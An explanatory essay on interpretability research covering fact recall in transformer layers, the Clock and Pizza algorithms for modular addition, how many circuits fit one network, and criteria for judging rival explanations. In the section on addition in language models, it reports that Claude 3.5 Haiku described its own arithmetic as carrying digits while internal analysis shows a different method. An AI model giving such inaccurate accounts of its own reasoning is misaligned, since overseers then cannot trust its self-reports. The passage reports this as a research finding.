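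Attention heads may store facts too. In 30.2% of the extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% of those in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found an attention head whose weights alone linked a token of the subject's name to the answer. Some heads contained hundreds of such links.

The steps may also overlap. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) found that models complete prompts like "The Colosseum is in the country of" by several independent mechanisms, each of which adds to the score of the right answer. If "Italy" scores highest because one mechanism raises the scores of things connected with the Colosseum and another raises the scores of countries, neither mechanism holds the whole fact.

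Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old models without gated feed-forward layers. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) compared several model families and found that early feed-forward layers again played a key part in recalling facts in GPT-type models, but that attention mattered more in models based on Qwen, a more recent family. The broad steps of recall could still be the same in both, but we can't assume that a new model stores facts where GPT-2 does.

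### Looking up an athlete's sport

If feed-forward layers look up a subject's properties, the next step is to explain how their neurons do it. In 2023, Nanda's team at Google DeepMind attempted this and chose a narrow task, recalling which sport an athlete plays. They isolated five feed-forward layers from a trained language model. Given little more than the sum of the vectors for the tokens in an athlete's name, these layers produced a vector from which a linear readout could identify the sport with 86% accuracy on a filtered set of athletes.

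The team could therefore say what the five layers computed but mostly failed to explain how, although they ruled out some simple hypotheses about the neurons. A lookup of this kind is hard to explain in smaller steps because it follows no rule. A network that does clock arithmetic can use one method for every pair of numbers, but nothing about "Michael" or "Jordan" separately implies basketball. The shortest accurate description may be a table of names and sports, in which case the intermediate activations needn't mean anything to us.

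The five layers may therefore be a counterexample to the idea that more detail always improves an explanation. Once we know the table, a list of what each neuron contributes to each athlete may not help us predict anything new. It would help with questions the table doesn't cover, such as which names the layers will confuse.

### How many facts a layer can hold

Work on *associative memories*, which are weights that link inputs to outputs, suggests another reason why the neurons are hard to read. Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, start with a single matrix. If $e_x$ is the vector for a subject and $u_{f(x)}$ the vector for its answer, the matrix is

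$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, e_x^\top$$

To recall a fact, we multiply $W$ by the subject's vector and choose the answer that best matches the result. Suppose France, Italy and Spain have the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), and Paris, Rome and Madrid have (−0.5, 0.87), (−0.5, −0.87) and (1, 0). Then

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} -0.75 & -1.30 \\ 1.30 & -0.75 \end{pmatrix}$$

For France, the result is (−0.75, 1.30), which gives Paris a score of 1.5 and Rome and Madrid −0.75 each. The matrix also gives the right capitals for Italy and Spain, so it holds three facts in two dimensions. If the country vectors had to be perpendicular, only two would fit. But each of the four weights contributes to at least two facts.

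A feed-forward layer can do the same on a larger scale. Nichani and colleagues prove that a layer with $m$ hidden neurons and $d$ input dimensions can hold $N$ associations if

$$m d \gtrsim N \cdot \text{polylog}(N)$$

where polylog(N) is some power of the logarithm of $N$, and the sign means "at least, up to a constant". The capacity therefore grows almost in proportion to the number of weights. The proof assumes that the vectors for subjects and answers point in random directions, that each subject has one answer, and that recall succeeds if the right answer gets the highest score. It shows that suitable weights exist with high probability.

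A layer with 1,600 dimensions and 6,400 hidden neurons could hold 6,400 facts if each neuron held one. The product $md$ is about 10 million, which would be roughly 1,600 facts per neuron without the constant and the logarithms. This isn't an actual count, because the logarithms can be large. For the single matrix, *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (2026) gives the condition as $d^2 \gg N(\log N)^4$, and the right-hand side is about 2.3 million for only 1,000 associations. Nichani and colleagues' experiments suggest that trained memories need far fewer weights, growing as $N \log N$. Even with a large correction, each neuron must help store many facts if the layer is to use its capacity well.

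Nichani and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer for a task where the model must find a subject and a relation among irrelevant tokens and give the answer. Either the attention weights or the feed-forward weights can store the facts, provided there are enough of those weights. So perfect recall doesn't show where a model stores its facts, and training could plausibly divide them differently between attention and feed-forward weights in GPT and Qwen. In a simplified version of the model, training passes through a stage where the output depends only on the relation. At that stage, a model asked for the capital of France would name a capital, but not necessarily Paris.

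It is easy to design a layer with one neuron per item. Wang and Sato (2025), in *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head*, define one in which each key detects a single token and its value contains the logarithm of each possible next token's probability. If "Kedavra" follows "Avada" 10% of the time, its entry in the value for "Avada" is −2.3. We could calculate every value in this layer from the training text, and on the strongest version of the key-value reading, we could do the same for trained layers. But this design needs a neuron for every token in the vocabulary, and many more for facts about combinations of tokens.

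Researchers have since designed more compact layers. *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025) describes a layer that computes a compressed version of each answer and then expands it. The number of facts it stores per weight approaches the best possible rate as the layer grows. *MLPs are Hebbians* (2026) describes a design whose weights can be calculated directly from the facts. This design still needs about 6 to 10 times as many parameters as a layer trained by gradient descent, so even the improved designs may not show how trained layers store facts.

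### Stores, retrieves, knows

The claim that feed-forward layers store facts is about implementation. The evidence supports it if "store" means that feed-forward weights contain information a model needs to recall facts. In GPT-2 and GPT-J, cancelling early feed-forward layers removes most of the associations from the subject's vector. The evidence doesn't support the claim that a particular fact is in four neurons or in layer 6, because edits work in many layers, attention weights also contain some of the associations, and a memory can spread every fact over weights that it also uses for other facts.

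"Retrieves" is a description at the algorithmic level, and it has better support. Geva and colleagues describe the order of the steps and predict what should fail when someone blocks a particular one. Their account would still hold if another model relied more on attention, as long as that model gathered associations with the subject and then used the relation to select one. It doesn't explain how the layers find the associations. For athletes' sports, this remained unexplained even after researchers had isolated the layers responsible.

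"Knows" is harder to assign to a level because people use it for what a whole system can do. At the computational level, a model knows Canada's capital if it gives the right city however someone phrases the question and uses that fact to answer related questions. No single component does this. ROME can make a feed-forward layer return "Rome" for Canada, but the rest of the model may still treat Ottawa as the capital.

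A model can also recall a fact when asked for it directly but fail to use it elsewhere. Wang, Chen and colleagues, in *Unveiling Factual Recall Behaviors of Large Language Models through Knowledge Neurons*, found that models sometimes take shortcuts on reasoning problems instead of recalling the facts they need. Strengthening the recall of those facts improved their reasoning. To explain what a model knows, researchers therefore need to explain when it recalls a fact as well as where the fact comes from.

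## Whether one behaviour has one correct explanation

Addition is a good test case for whether a behaviour has one correct explanation. It follows a rule, unlike the lookup of athletes' sports, which was hard to explain partly because no rule connects the names to the sports. Researchers therefore know exactly what a network that adds correctly computes, and only have to find out how. They have proposed several explanations of small networks that add, but disagree about which are true of the same trained models.

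### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a transformer to add modulo 113, which means giving the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. For example, 50 + 70 is 120, so the answer is 7. The model had one attention layer and one feed-forward layer with 512 hidden neurons, and it trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too. Researchers call this delayed generalisation *grokking*.

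The model turns numbers into angles. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ has the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. To add two angles, it is enough to know their sines and cosines:

$$\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb) = \cos(w(a+b))$$

$$\sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb) = \sin(w(a+b))$$

The model mainly uses five frequencies, one of which is 14. At that frequency, each step around the circle is about 44.6°, so after removing full turns, 50 is at 70.1° and 70 is at 242.1°. The cosines are 0.34 and −0.47, and the sines are 0.94 and −0.88. The left-hand side of the cosine identity is 0.34 × (−0.47) − 0.94 × (−0.88) = 0.67, which is the cosine of 312.2°, the angle for 7.

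The model scores each candidate answer $c$ by $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, which is 1 when $c$ is correct. One frequency isn't enough, because eight steps of 44.6° make almost a full turn, so 15 scores nearly as well as 7. The other frequencies separate them:

| Frequency | Score for 7 | Score for 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.99 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.82 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.42 |
| **Sum** | **5** | **1.40** |

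(The trained model gives some frequencies more weight than others.)

A sum of five such waves accounted for 95% of the variance in the model's scores. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the model's predictions clearly worse, while keeping only those five reduced its error by 70%. These results are strong evidence that the model uses these frequencies, but weaker evidence about how it multiplies the sines and cosines, since the feed-forward layer can only add up its inputs and apply a ReLU.

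### A second algorithm for the same sum

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this method *Clock* and argued that attention does the multiplication. An attention head multiplies the information it moves by proportions that depend on the input. To see what happens without input-dependent proportions, they trained networks to add modulo 59 with attention that always weighted both numbers equally. These networks also learned the task, using a method the team called *Pizza*.

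Pizza takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 2 is at 60° and 4 is at 120°, so their midpoint lies in the direction of 90°. Doubling that angle gives 180°, or 6 o'clock. In general, the midpoint is

$$\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big)\,\Big(\cos\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

The factor in front can be negative, which turns the midpoint to face the opposite way, but doubling the angle removes the difference. The factor can also be zero. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other, so their midpoint is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8. Pizza therefore can't tell 1 + 7 from 2 + 8 on this circle, while Clock can. The two methods predict different scores:

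$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \big|\cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\big|\,\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Zhong and colleagues compared these predictions by keeping only one circle at a time in a network's number vectors. In the network with constant attention, the Pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variance in the scores and the Clock formula for about 75%. Accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers that were certain distances apart, as Pizza predicts. In a network with ordinary attention, accuracy didn't depend on the distance.

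The team also measured whether small changes to the two numbers' vectors affected the scores in the same way, as they should in Pizza. The similarity was 99% with constant attention and 33% with ordinary attention. As the influence of learned attention gradually increased, networks switched from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched later. Some networks seemed to use both. Many may use other methods, since only about a third of the one-layer networks that learned the task met a strict test for circular number vectors.

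If these results hold, they also answer Shapiro's objection to multiple realisation. The networks do the same job in causally different ways, because opposite numbers cause trouble for only one of the methods.

### What the feed-forward layer adds up

Zhong and colleagues confirmed that the feed-forward layer doubles the angle by running it on every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, explained how it does this in networks with constant attention. Each neuron has its own offset angle, or *phase*, $\phi$. Its input weights make it respond to the midpoint's direction plus $\phi$, and its output weights favour answers in a wave shifted by $2\phi$. Adding up many neurons with evenly spread phases approximates an integral:

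$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \text{ReLU}\big[\cos(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2} + \phi)\big]\,\cos(wc + 2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

Each neuron contributes one rectangle to an estimate of the area under a curve. With four neurons, at phases of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, the estimate is crude. For a midpoint at 20°, they give $|\cos 20°| - |\sin 20°| = 0.60$, whereas the cosine of the doubled angle is 0.77. The trained layer divides 512 neurons among a handful of frequencies, so its estimate can be much more accurate.

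The weights fit this account closely. Each neuron's output phase was almost exactly twice its input phase ($R^2 > 0.99$), and the phases were roughly evenly spaced. Yip and colleagues confirmed the pattern in another 150 transformers.

In the key-value reading, each of these neurons is a memory whose key detects a range of midpoints and whose value favours certain answers. That description is true, but we couldn't tell from a list of all 512 keys and values that the neurons together double an angle. To explain the doubling, we need to describe how the phases relate across neurons.

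Yip and colleagues also found that these networks use extra frequencies, each twice one of the main ones. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle at one frequency land on the same point at double that frequency, so the extra frequency helps with the pairs that Pizza handles badly. A complete Pizza network can therefore give scores that look more like Clock's, so we can't reliably tell from its answers which method it uses.

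### One algorithm after all?

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that Clock and Pizza are two ways to carry out the same, more abstract algorithm. This algorithm resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7, it could be 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves a remainder of 10 when divided by 13, it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on, so it must be 10, the only number on both lists.

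A prime such as 113 can't be split into 7 and 13 in this way, but each frequency narrows the candidates similarly. In the table above, frequency 14 leaves both 7 and 15 as good candidates, and frequency 35 eliminates 15. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The numbers of frequencies in their trained networks fitted a logarithmic curve well.

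So whether the networks share an algorithm depends partly on how much detail we include in describing it. The abstract version explains why a few frequencies are enough and why networks with different designs resemble each other. It doesn't predict which pairs of numbers a network will handle poorly, because that depends on how the network combines the two angles.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and deny that Clock and Pizza are different in practice. They examined the inputs to the feed-forward neurons at a single frequency in the trained Clock and Pizza networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. If attention had already added the angles, these inputs should lie on the rim of a circle. In both networks they filled a disc, as midpoints do, and two dimensions accounted for more than 99% of their variation.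 The neurons' activity also depended on the distance between the two numbers. They conclude that Clock is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in training.

Their evidence comes from what attention passes on, which is where the methods should differ. It needn't conflict with Nanda and colleagues' finding that most neurons' activations look like products of sines and cosines, because they measured activations after the ReLU, which can create such products from a plain sum. But a shared disc doesn't explain why the two kinds of network respond so differently to small changes in their inputs. Not all researchers have adopted the new view. In October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* still described Nanda and colleagues' network as a Clock.

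### Addition in language models

Language models learn addition along with everything else, and explanations of how they add are less exact. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used attribution graphs to study how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found two parallel routes, one of which estimates the size of the answer, roughly 92. The other works out the last digit, using a lookup feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and favours answers ending in 5. If the estimate narrows the answer to between 88 and 97, the only number in that range ending in 5 is 95.

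When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the ones and carrying the 1. That account fits every correct sum, but the graph shows a different method. The graph depends on learned features that only approximate the feed-forward layers, so it is more reliable about the two broad routes than about any single feature.

Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues reached a related conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), a study of several open models, including GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B. A small share of feed-forward neurons accounted for most of the models' accuracy on arithmetic. Each neuron responded to a simple pattern, such as a number within some range or with a certain last digit, and raised the scores of matching answers. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics" because no single step computes the sum and the order of the heuristics doesn't matter.

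In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark also studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, and proposed an algorithm close to Clock. They found that the models represent numbers on a helix, which combines a line for size with circles that have periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100, and argued that the models add by rotating along it.

These explanations overlap. A neuron that responds to numbers ending in 6 responds to one position on a circle that repeats every 10. The heuristics might describe how individual neurons read from the helix and write to it. The two accounts differ on whether the neurons jointly follow one rule, as neurons do in Yip and colleagues' networks. If they do, researchers should be able to predict a neuron's output weights from its input weights. This would work much less well if the neurons were a loose collection of heuristics.

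### How many circuits fit one network

The rival explanations so far have mostly concerned different networks, but in 2025 Maxime Méloux and colleagues asked whether a single fixed network has only one explanation. They trained networks on simple logic functions and kept them small enough to search exhaustively for circuits that reproduce the behaviour and algorithms that pass the tests of causal abstraction. They found many of both. Sun and Toneva describe the relationship between algorithms and circuits as many-to-many.

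A two-neuron network shows how this can happen. Its inputs $a$ and $b$ are each 0 or 1, and it should answer "yes" when exactly one of them is 1:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(a+b), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(a+b-1), \qquad y = h_1 - 2h_2$$

The network answers "yes" when $y$ is above 0.5. We could say that $h_1$ records whether at least one input is on, or that it counts how many are on. Suppose we patch $h_1$ from the input (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), so that it changes from 1 to 2. The answer is "yes" before and after, which fits both descriptions. But $y$ also rises from 1 to 2, and only the counting description predicts that. So the number of explanations that fit depends on how much of the behaviour they have to reproduce.

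Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched pretrained language models, mainly GPT-2, for different circuits that do the same task. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between its components and looked for small sets that could do a task with every other connection set to zero. After finding one set, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections. In the task of supplying the name that appears only once, one set of 1,158 connections and another of 1,289 both ranked the right name higher every time. The two sets shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all those in either set. In eight other tasks, pairs of circuits shared between 5% and 11%.

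Standard search methods were also unstable. One found different circuits when the researchers changed the order in which it examined attention heads, and another did so when they changed the names in the sentences.

Chen and colleagues conclude that each circuit is only one of many ways in which the model supports the task. Their results show that a circuit's success in isolation doesn't make it *the* mechanism. Some of the numbers, however, suggest more common structure than that conclusion implies:

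- Two random sets of those sizes would share about 46 connections, so 96 is twice what we would expect by chance.
- Across 20 searches for the name task, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Random sets would almost certainly have none in common. Those 11 connections alone chose the right name more than 90% of the time.
- Removing the 1,158 connections of one circuit from the full model cut its accuracy to 46%, about as good as guessing. Yet 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 connections were still in place. Either the few shared connections matter a great deal, or the rest of the model gets in the way.

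The team then found a chain of three connections that chose the right name 86.7% of the time. It runs from the input through the first feed-forward layer and one attention head in layer 10 to the output. They argue that even these connections aren't indispensable, because cutting any one of them in the full model left accuracy above 99%. Cutting any two reduced it to about 31%. The chain alone can't easily explain why the second cut lowers accuracy so much, since the first already breaks the chain.

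When the researchers prohibited all three connections, their search found no good circuit for the whole task. It succeeded when they split the task by word order, but the split makes the task easier. In sentences like "Ida and Tom went to the shop, and Tom gave a book to", the answer is always the name that came first, so a circuit can succeed without detecting which name is repeated.

The three-connection circuit may also work differently from the full model. It connects only the information that the head copies, not the inputs that guide its attention, so the head presumably attends to every word about equally. The original study of this task in GPT-2 found that this head normally lowers the scores of the names it attends to. If it lowers the score of every name in the sentence, it lowers the repeated name's score twice, which leaves the other name ahead. This method would do the task,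 but it would be a poor explanation of the full model, in which other heads find and copy the right name.

Circuits varied less when they had to meet a stricter test. Those found by one search method shared as little as 6.4% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, but at least 34% when they had to match the full model's probabilities for every word. Chen and colleagues think the extra overlap comes from preserving behaviour unrelated to the task. It could equally mean that "chooses the right name" is too incomplete a description of the behaviour to identify a single mechanism.

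### When two explanations are the same

Counting explanations requires a rule for when two are the same. Sun and Toneva propose that two explanations are equivalent if every network that carries out one also carries out the other. By this rule, Clock and Pizza are different if some network uses only one of them. The abstract remainder algorithm is different from both. For example, every network that uses Pizza carries it out, but a network could carry it out without using Pizza.

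Nobody can check every possible network, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence by a procedure that doesn't require knowing either explanation:

1. Take two networks. Make variants of each by altering components outside its circuit, which shouldn't affect the explanation.
2. Compare a network's internal representations with those of its own variant and with those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations.
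3. Repeat many times, and count how often the network's own variant is closer.

The score is 1 if the variant is closer half the time, because the comparison then doesn't distinguish the two networks, and 0 if the variant is always closer. For example, if the variant is closer in 190 of 200 comparisons, the score is 0.1, and if it is closer in 110, the score is 0.9.

They tested this on networks that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and generated 100 networks for each. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, while pairs with one sorting and one counting algorithm averaged only 0.01, so the score also reflects degrees of similarity. On the name task in pretrained models, scores averaged 0.73 within the Pythia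 family, 0.92 within the GPT-2 family and 0.13 between the two.

This makes it possible to study a small model and apply the results to a larger one. But researchers have to start from a circuit to know which components they can safely alter. If Chen and colleagues are right that one model has many circuits, two researchers could start from different ones, generate different variants and disagree about whether the same pair of networks is equivalent. We also can't tell from a high score what the shared explanation is.

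### Choosing between rivals

Sometimes rival explanations of the same network contradict each other. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) describe one case in networks that combine permutations, which are ways of reordering a list. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues explained the networks by a generalisation of Clock, while Dashiell Stander and colleagues explained them by sets of related permutations. Both accounts seemed valid, but they proposed mechanisms that were inconsistent with each other.

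Ayonrinde and Jaburi first require an explanation to concern real entities inside the model, describe a causal chain from input to output, and make testable predictions. Among the explanations that qualify, they compare *explanatory virtues*, properties that they take to be signs of truth. They consider three of these most important for choosing between rivals:

- *Simplicity*, which can mean positing few entities, having a short description, or being the output of a short program. These can rank explanations differently.
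- *Fruitfulness*, or how well the explanation predicts data that nobody had when they proposed it.
- Being *hard to vary*, an idea from the physicist David Deutsch. An explanation has this virtue if no small edit improves the balance between fit and complexity.

They express the last one as a score:

$$hv(E) = \log P(\text{data} \mid E) - k(E)$$

where $k(E)$ is the explanation's complexity. Suppose an explanation has a complexity of 100 bits and a log-probability of −20, for a score of −120. Adding a special exception costs 15 bits. If this raises the log-probability by only 5, the score falls to −130, and we should leave the exception out. If it raises it by 18, the score rises to −117, so the original explanation was too easy to improve.

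Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, build their criterion on description length. The cost of describing a model is the length of the explanation plus the length of the corrections needed to recover what the model does:

$$L(\text{model}) = L(\text{explanation}) + L(\text{model} \mid \text{explanation})$$

A researcher sets a limit on how inaccurate the explanation may be, then chooses the least complex explanation within that limit, rather than simply minimising the total of inaccuracy and complexity. Gauderis and colleagues accept that complexity depends partly on the interpreter's goals, background and abilities.

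### What these criteria pick in the arithmetic networks

The choice of explanation can depend on the limit we set on inaccuracy. In Zhong and colleagues' network with constant attention, the Clock formula accounted for about 75% of the variance in the scores and the longer Pizza formula for about 99%. If we accept anything above 70%, we choose the Clock formula because it is shorter, even though that network can't add angles with its attention. If we require 90%, we choose Pizza. The rule doesn't include a way to set the limit.

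Matching the outputs perfectly isn't enough either. The shortest description of what Nanda and colleagues' network computes is "add the numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113". This gives all the right answers but doesn't describe how the network finds them. Gauderis and colleagues guard against this by requiring the explanation to recover what each component does. But their method also looks for simpler ways to divide the model into components while preserving its overall behaviour. If a researcher may replace the network's own parts with any others that compute the same function, an adder and a divider would qualify. Ayonrinde and Jaburi rule this out by requiring an explanation to refer to real entities, which is a condition on what the explanation is about rather than a preference for simplicity.

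Simplicity also depends on the language of the description. Researchers had found that networks trained to multiply modulo a prime seemed to use every frequency, and inferred that they worked less intelligibly than networks that add. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this apparent complexity to the use of a form of Fourier analysis suited to addition. A form suited to multiplication shows that the same networks use few frequencies, because they use logarithms to turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for instance, each number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, they can be multiplied by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5. A complicated explanation may therefore be a sign that we lack the right concepts, and we can't always tell in advance whether it is.

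Fruitfulness is a better guide, provided that the new predictions differ between the rival explanations. Nanda and colleagues used their explanation to track the network during training. They measured how well the network would do with only the five key frequencies, and found that this restricted performance began to improve before performance on new pairs did. The generalising mechanism had formed gradually, before the apparent jump. This was an impressive result for the explanation, but Pizza uses circles and frequencies too. The measurement would have worked just as well if the network had been averaging positions instead of adding angles, so it doesn't favour either explanation. The two explanations predict different scores for pairs of opposite numbers, so those scores can help us choose between them.

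Yip and colleagues used their account to derive a limit on the feed-forward layer's error from the weights, without running the layer on every pair of numbers. A merely convenient explanation would probably fail this test, because the limit would be too loose to be useful unless the neurons' phases were spread out and doubled from input to output. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider proofs of this kind promising. But such a proof applies only where its assumptions hold, in this case to a layer that receives midpoints. It doesn't show whether attention in another network has already added the angles, which is the point on which the Clock and Pizza accounts differ.
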